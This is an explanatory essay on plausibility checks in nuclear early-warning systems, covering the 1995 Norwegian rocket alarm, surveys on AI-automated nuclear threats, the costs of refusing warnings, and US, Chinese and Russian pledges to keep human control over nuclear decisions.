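Checks based on physical measurements are harder to exploit than checks based on what an attack should look like. An attacker can choose how many missiles to launch, on what course and when, including during a summit meeting. It is much harder to launch a missile without producing a hot plume or a radar echo. An attacker could try to hide the missiles by feeding false data into the warning computers, a technique called spoofing, but would have to falsify the data from every sensor that might reveal them.

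### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators had to judge whether a single rocket was the start of a larger attack. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights.

Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries on 21 December, announcing a launch between 15 January and 10 February. The letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, according to a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which Senator Roberts (1998) reprinted in *NATO Expansion*. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one was bigger than any of them.

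The radars could measure the speed and position of the rocket's parts, but not their size. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction of the flight, the first two stages fell away below the radar horizon, and the burnt-out third stage then rose into view behind the fourth. The discarded first stage of an American Trident submarine missile would trail behind the rest in much the same way. The rocket also ejected its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would.

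By Petrov's reasoning, one missile flying away from Russia would be an absurd way to start a war, but this one crossed the route that American ICBMs would take from their main bases to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars and hidden a much larger attack. Western officials later suggested that Russia may also have feared the explosion's electromagnetic pulse would disable its command system.

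A blinding attack would also defeat a check for agreement between sensors if the check treated a blinded radar as one that had detected nothing. The sudden loss of a radar could be evidence of an attack.

Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of Russia's nuclear briefcase, said the operators could be reprimanded for raising a false alarm, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert upwards because he thought that was better than being blamed for a disaster. By reporting their uncertainty honestly, the operators gave each superior a reason to leave the judgement to somebody higher.

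In Devyanin's account, the alert then reached the three nuclear briefcases, which were with President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men conferred by telephone and followed the rocket on their screens. Officials reportedly ended the alert after about ten minutes, when the rocket was near its highest point.

Russian satellites showed that no missiles had left their silos in the United States, so the explosion could not have been hiding a large ICBM attack. But they could not rule out more Trident launches from the Atlantic or Pacific. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow within ten minutes of the first radar detection, so waiting that long could have used up all the warning time if the attack had been real.

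### How dangerous the alert was

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." The physicist Theodore Postol argues in *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (Common Dreams, 2015) that Russia might have launched its missiles if the same alert had come during a political crisis. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger.

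Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both sides, including Podvig's, who rates the danger 3 out of 10. He thinks the alarm probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but not Yeltsin, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He seems to have changed his mind since co-writing the 2000 reconstruction, which says that Yeltsin was directly involved.

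Many of the people who described the incident had something to gain from their version. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin mentioned his briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power while the war in Chechnya was going badly. Another newspaper, Izvestia, reported that officers in the warning forces used the incident to resist a reorganisation. Western critics of launch on warning had a reason to stress the danger, and Wright (2015) ends *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* by calling for the United States to take its land-based missiles off alert.

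According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia has never officially disclosed the details, though its military insisted that the system had stopped the alarm as intended. The evidence that Russia came close to launching is weak. Its leaders faced only one missile, which was flying away from them, and relations with the United States were good. Postol's concern about a crisis is harder to dismiss, because leaders would no longer have had good relations as a reason to doubt an attack.

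PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* treats the incident as evidence that Russia had no system that launched automatically on warning. The incident is weaker evidence about Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions, not just a warning, to launch.

In January 1999 Norway launched a similar rocket. The Jamestown Foundation reported that this time Russian forces detected it and confirmed that it was harmless. A program could do part of this check by comparing each launch with a list of announced ones. But an attacker could announce a research flight and launch a warhead instead, so the program should treat an announced launch as harmless only while the rocket stays on its announced path.

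### Making a threat that nobody can stop

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer does not take that retaliation into account unless somebody programs it to. A leader who gives it control is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, so that only the other driver can swerve.

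Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a government could use automation to protect a conquest. *Delegating Destruction* describes three survey experiments that tested this idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

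Members of the public each read one version. The second survey left out a sentence stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the difference. British members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
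| Number of participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

Only the first survey found that automation made the threat both more believable and more effective. The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure how likely this was when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

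These results are only indirect evidence about plausibility checks. The surveys compared a computer with Putin, not with an officer who might doubt a warning. They also concerned a threat to use nuclear weapons first. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so automation can add less credibility to it. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of this.

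Schwartz and Horowitz consider automation extremely dangerous and do not recommend it. But they point out that a country might back down partly because it fears the machine could fire by mistake.

### What a chance of refusal costs

Suppose a country could retaliate with 1,000 warheads if it launched on warning. If somebody rejects a true warning, it can use only the warheads that survive the attack. With q as the chance of rejection and S as the number of survivors, the attacker should expect

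(1 − q) × 1,000 + q × S

warheads in return. The table uses invented numbers.

| Chance that someone rejects a true warning | Expected retaliation if none survive | Expected retaliation if 600 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 960 |
| 50% | 500 | 800 |
| 100% | 0 | 600 |

A chance of refusal therefore reduces the retaliation an attacker can expect on average. But suppose the harm from even 100 warheads would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. An attacker who decides by the average would then need more than a 90 percent chance of refusal, even against a country that would lose every warhead, though a desperate leader might accept a lower chance.

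The check also prevents mistaken launches. Suppose that without it there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a false alarm causing a launch, and that the check would stop 90 percent of these launches. It would then prevent about one mistaken launch every 1,100 years. If a mistaken launch and an enemy attack would be equally disastrous, the check is worth having unless it provokes an extra attack at least that often. Nobody knows either rate, but anyone arguing for automation has to show that the check would cause more wars than it prevents.

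### Officials who opposed launching on warning

Some American officials thought launch on warning was too dangerous, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, the White House official who would listen to the false alert of June 1980, recommended cancelling a new option to launch under attack. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American ICBMs were under attack. He also objected that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

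Harold Brown, by contrast, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a prompt launch would help deter an attack on American silos. Later, as defence secretary, he supported the option and wrote to President Carter in 1980 that the warning system had to rely on human safeguards. The two positions are compatible only if people have time to use those safeguards before the missiles must be launched.

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, preferred to have enough missiles that the country could wait out an attack before retaliating. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived.

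### Ways to wait without inviting an attack

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue that American forces can already survive a first strike well enough to wait before retaliating. They cite simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive. Their proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order a delayed strike. The forces would carry it out even if he died, but he could cancel it if the warning proved false.

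This would reduce the pressure to decide before the first explosion, but it shares a weakness with Patriot's automatic mode, because the weapons fire unless somebody stops them. An enemy could fake an attack on several warning systems and then disrupt communications to block the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues reply that other communication links should still work, since a false attack would not have damaged them.

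Waiting is harder for a country with vulnerable forces. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Trident II missiles could in theory destroy almost all of Russia's land-based missiles before Russia could launch them. Such a country may see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation, though more survivable weapons would do the same without the risk of a mistaken automatic launch.

A government could also keep its checks secret, so that an enemy would not know what kind of attack would be dismissed as a false alarm. Similarly, under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. But the officers who apply secret checks have to know them, and a spy could learn them from those officers.

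Randomising the rule would make it less useful to a spy. Suppose a program picks a number from 1 to 10 each day and holds any alarm showing that many launches or fewer. An alarm from a five-missile attack would go straight through whenever the number was below five, which is a 40 percent chance. But a false alarm of five missiles, like Petrov's, would have the same chance of going through, so randomising the rule reduces protection against accidents by as much as it deters deception.

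### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. "Informing" could cover warning systems, but the commitment does not specify what the human must check.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement covers the decision but not the information used to make it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, only evidence that the two countries had the same intent.

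Donald Trump and Xi have since made broader but vaguer commitments. In its summary of their September 2026 meeting, the Chinese government affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The US government announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in its own summary. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures include no enforcement or verification.

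The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Bessent also said humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes, a weaker requirement than human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Issuing a missile warning is probably not a "major military action", so the understanding may not apply to warning systems.

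Russia had made no comparable pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their study in January 2026. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC*, a weak source, says the three countries discussed such a pledge in November. It also says that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems.

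A president could keep all these promises and still give the order because of a machine's mistake, for example if the software that combined the sensor data hid a disagreement between sensors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends independent reviews of nuclear systems that take account of AI.

In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same words for different levels of automation. To cover warning systems, the definition would have to specify what evidence people see and what authority they have to question it.

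War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) proposes setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, much as regulators set safety standards for civilian nuclear power. The limit would apply to the whole system, including its warning software, whether or not a human gave the final order. But somebody would have to estimate the probability. Like Marsh's estimate for accidental war, this one would depend heavily on how often one fault misleads both kinds of sensor, which nobody has measured.
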